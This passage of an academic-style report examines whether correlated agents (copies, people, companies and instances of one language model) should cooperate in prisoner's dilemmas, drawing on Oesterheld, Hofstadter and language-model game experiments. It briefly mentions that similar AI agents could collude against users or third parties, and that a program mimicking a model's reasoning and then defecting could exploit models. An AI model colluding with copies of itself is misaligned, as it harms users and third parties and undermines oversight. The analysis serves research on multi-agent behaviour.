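The framework also gives a reason to expect such correlations. Its ideal agents start with a prior that favours universes with short programs. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter program than one containing two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the program can contain the shared part once and use it twice. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity of two agents by how well their programs compress together. They prove that, under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

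Measuring similarity this way somewhat weakens MacAskill's example. Adding one instruction to reverse the sign turns a description of the ordinary calculator into a description of the foreign one. The two therefore compress well together however one reads the minus sign, and there is no need to decide whether their algorithms are "the same".

But two programs can compress well together and still act differently. DupocBot and CupodBot are the same program with C and D exchanged, yet when they meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The "some information" that the theorem guarantees may also be too little, since it means only that the link is not zero. With the payoffs used here, the other player's probability of cooperating must be at least 33 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. The framework defines similarity between real agents but gives no practical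 way to measure it, because no computer could calculate a prior over all computable universes.

### Correlation between agents who are not copies

Oesterheld argues that correlation extends beyond exact copies. If one copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the rules of the game in a different font, these differences should not affect how they reason about the game, so their decisions remain strongly correlated. Two agents need to share only whatever determines the decision at hand. If someone takes an action only for a certain reason, her action is no evidence about people to whom that reason means nothing. For example, a person who cooperates only because she accepts the argument from similarity learns nothing from her choice about opponents who reject that argument.

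The same principle prevents an agent from exempting himself. In Oesterheld's example, a player called Dennis wants the shared policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because he would gain if everyone else cooperated while he defected. Every other player has the same reason to exempt herself, so if Dennis acts on it, he should expect the others to do the same.

Oesterheld also doubts that people correlate only with copies who share their goals, since agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. With many players, even a weak correlation can justify cooperating. In a game he adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people each either cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Cooperating is worth more than the $5 if it is evidence that more than 2.5 additional players will cooperate. For that, each of the other 19 players must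 be just over 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. With a billion correlated players, one percentage point each would mean ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld is considering civilisations across a multiverse rather than a population on Earth.

Some defenders of functional decision theory would say that two whole people never run the same program but may both contain the same smaller one. Two people who add 6288 and 1048 can use the same procedure although their minds differ in almost every other way. Similarly, two people might contain the same procedure for choosing in a simple symmetric game. Howard relied on a similar idea when he proposed programs that look for a matching subroutine. Both ideas face the problem that the shared procedure has to control the action. A person can follow an argument for cooperation to its conclusion and then defect because she is tired or suspicious.

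Correlated agents can lose their reason to cooperate if they learn too much about each other's choices. Oesterheld imagines a player in the 20-person game who is about to post her answer, "cooperate". A postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the answers tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she does better by defecting. The same would be true if the postal worker had predicted that everyone would cooperate. Oesterheld therefore argues that correlated players should commit, before hearing any prediction, to cooperating regardless of what it is.

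FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. It has no reason to defect after finding the proof, since the proof exists only because its opponent's action depends on FairBot's program. Two people in separate rooms can't rely on such a dependence. For them, the argument from correlation requires that each knows they reason alike but doesn't know what the other has chosen.

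### Two people

Suppose two colleagues play a single prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Neither has a program text, and no agreed language describes how both of them think, so the tests for comparing programs don't apply. They can claim at most that the same considerations will determine this particular choice for both, and evidence for that has to come from how people behave.

Hofstadter tried a many-player version on 20 friends and colleagues, of whom 14 defected and six cooperated. Oesterheld reproduces their explanations. Scott Buresh, who defected, assumed that everyone was reasoning as he was. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group. He used the similarity between players only to predict a fixed number of cooperators.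 Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want to go on record as a defector in an international magazine. Someone persuaded by Hofstadter's argument would also have cooperated, but Brenner's reason was different, so his choice was poor evidence about what such a person would do.

An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), which Oesterheld also discusses, comes closer to isolating the effect of correlation. People defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know. Someone who reasons only about causes should defect in all three cases, while someone who treats her own choice as evidence of the other player's has a reason to cooperate only when she does not know what the other did. A wish to repay kindness does not explain the pattern, since it should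 produce the most cooperation when the other player has already cooperated. The usual explanation is that the subjects reasoned badly. The percentages cannot rule that out, and they do not show that any two subjects' choices were correlated.

People can also be mistaken about which similarities matter. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A shared birthday has no obvious bearing on how two people reason about a game.

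Even when two people cooperate, it is hard to tell whether they did so because they are similar. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If she cares about the other's payoff more than 1/3 as much as her own, she should cooperate even if their choices are independent. If she doesn't care about it at all, she should still cooperate under evidential reasoning when her cooperation raises the probability of the other's by more than 1/3. Because the threshold is the same in both cases, an observer cannot tell from one cooperative choice whether she acted from sympathy or because of the correlation.

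Barasz and colleagues' warnings about their results also apply here. A player who cares enough about the other's welfare is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and no strategy is best against every opponent. The agents they study are formulas that act on everything Peano Arithmetic can prove, which no person can do.

Oesterheld concludes that correlated decisions rarely matter between people on Earth. There are few people compared with the agents in a multiverse, and a person can usually learn more about others from their past behaviour than from her own choice. People also tend to meet again, which gives them an ordinary reason to cooperate now so that others will cooperate with them later.

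### Two companies

Companies come closer than people to having programs, because they write down charters, procedures and purchasing rules. For example, two fishing companies might share a stretch of water, where each cooperates by keeping to a quota and defects by exceeding it. The payoffs are the same as in the rest of this report.

Each board's members have their own careers to consider, and the companies' written rules rarely cover everything that might sway them. This weakens the argument that the two boards should cooperate because they will decide alike. Kundu and colleagues write that researchers have often treated reasoning from similarity as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to people or firms. Boards that hire the same consultants may well reach the same decision, but to rely on this, each board would need evidence that the advice determines the other's choice, not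 merely that both received it.

The companies could instead play something like a program game by publishing their rules. Each might announce, "We keep to the quota if the other company has published this same rule." This is CliqueBot as a company policy, and it requires no theory of how boards think. A board that publishes a different rule loses the other company's cooperation, so each board has an ordinary causal reason to keep this one.

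However, a company may not run the program it publishes. Its board can leave the rule in place and secretly order its boats to exceed the quota. If the other company responds only to the published text and never learns of the order, the rule gives no protection. Suppose instead that the other company discovers the order in time with probability d, and then exceeds the quota too. A cheating board gets 3(1 − d) on average, compared with 2 for keeping to the quota. Cheating therefore brings no gain if d is at least 1/3. Inspections and tracking devices on the boats would do more for cooperation than making the boards more alike.

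The companies might also hand the decision to identical copies of the same software, which will act alike if they receive the same data. But the boards are separate players, because either can replace its copy or change the settings. So whether the agents count as copies depends on whether "agent" means the software or the company that chose it. Outsiders may not want the companies to succeed. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AI agents could collude against users or third parties.

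### Two instances of one language model

Two instances of a language model satisfy some of the five claims better than people or companies can. Their weights are a file that anyone with access can compare character by character, and the same code turns those weights into text. Whether they act alike depends on what else they receive:

```
def model_game(prompt1, prompt2):
    a = model(weights, prompt1, random1)
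    b = model(weights, prompt2, random2)
    return payoff(a, b)
```

If two instances of a model receive the same prompt and always pick the most likely answer, the situation is `copy_game`, and they act alike. In practice the prompts usually differ, and each instance draws its words at random. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same base model, numerical precision in its weights, surrounding software and instructions.

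Differences that seem irrelevant to the game can affect a model's choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese. Models that received lower total penalties in English tended to receive higher ones in Vietnamese. An instance that is prompted in a different language from its opponent should therefore not readily assume that they will choose alike, even if it knows they have the same weights.

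Random sampling need not destroy the correlation. Suppose an instance thinks its weights are equally likely to make it cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time, whatever the prompt. If it finds itself cooperating, it should conclude that its weights are probably the cooperative kind and expect its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.82. If it finds itself defecting, that probability is 0.18. Cooperation is then worth 3 × 0.82 − 1 = 1.46 and defection 3 × 0.18 = 0.54, so an evidential reasoner cooperates.

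Now suppose there is also an even chance that the opponent's prompt overrides its weights, so that the opponent chooses as if by tossing a coin. The two probabilities become 0.66 and 0.34. Cooperation is worth 0.98 and defection 1.02, so the same reasoner defects. The weights are still identical, but uncertainty about the opponent's prompt has weakened the correlation just enough to change the decision.

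Several experiments have placed instances of one model in the same game, but few test this reasoning directly. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which all agents shared one model and received identical prompts, but could also see the history of their interactions. As these histories diverge, the agents' inputs diverge too, and each agent gains the usual reasons to reward or punish particular partners.

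*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied what models knew about their opponents. In its third experiment, four instances of the same model with the same instructions played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. In some games, the researchers told the instances that they were playing against themselves, and in others only that they were playing against other AI agents. The players were copies in both conditions, so any difference in their contributions came from what they had been told.

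The effect depended on the model and its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to put the common good first, contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if told it was playing against itself. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when instructed to maximise its own payoff. Llama 4 Maverick, with the same selfish instruction, stopped contributing sooner if told. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly. Someone who accepts the copy argument and cares only about her own payoff should contribute more on learning that the others are copies, but only Qwen3 clearly did so.

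In their other two experiments, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 with Qwen3, but falsely told some of the models that they were playing against themselves. This changed contributions by as much as 4 points. In the first of these experiments, every model except Llama 4 tended to give less when told this if it was instructed to serve the common good, and more if it was instructed to be selfish. Believing that one faces a copy can thus affect behaviour even when the belief is false, and it can reduce cooperation. The models also saw the results of every round, so their later contributions may partly reflect earlier ones. But in the first experiment, there was already a gap of two to three points for every model except Llama 4 in the opening round, before the models had seen any results.

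A model also has to accept that similarity is a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of models playing a single game. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and rarely by the players' combined welfare. But their conclusions differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, less at higher scores, and never at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

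Models are also unreliable judges of how similar they are. When Kundu and colleagues scored similarity by matching answers to a difficult exam, the models nearly always defected and received an average payoff of 1.02, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead read its opponent's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62, because the models rated themselves as much more similar than their answers suggested. These high ratings raised their payoffs because their opponents gave high ratings too. A program that wrote similar reasoning and then defected could exploit models that judge similarity this way.

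For cooperation, running the same model may matter less than expecting to reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln that told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation followed whether the agents expected shared reasoning, not whether they ran the same model. This fits the copy argument, in which identical weights matter only as evidence that two instances will choose alike. Instances of the same model may choose differently if their prompts differ, while different models may still agree on a particular choice.
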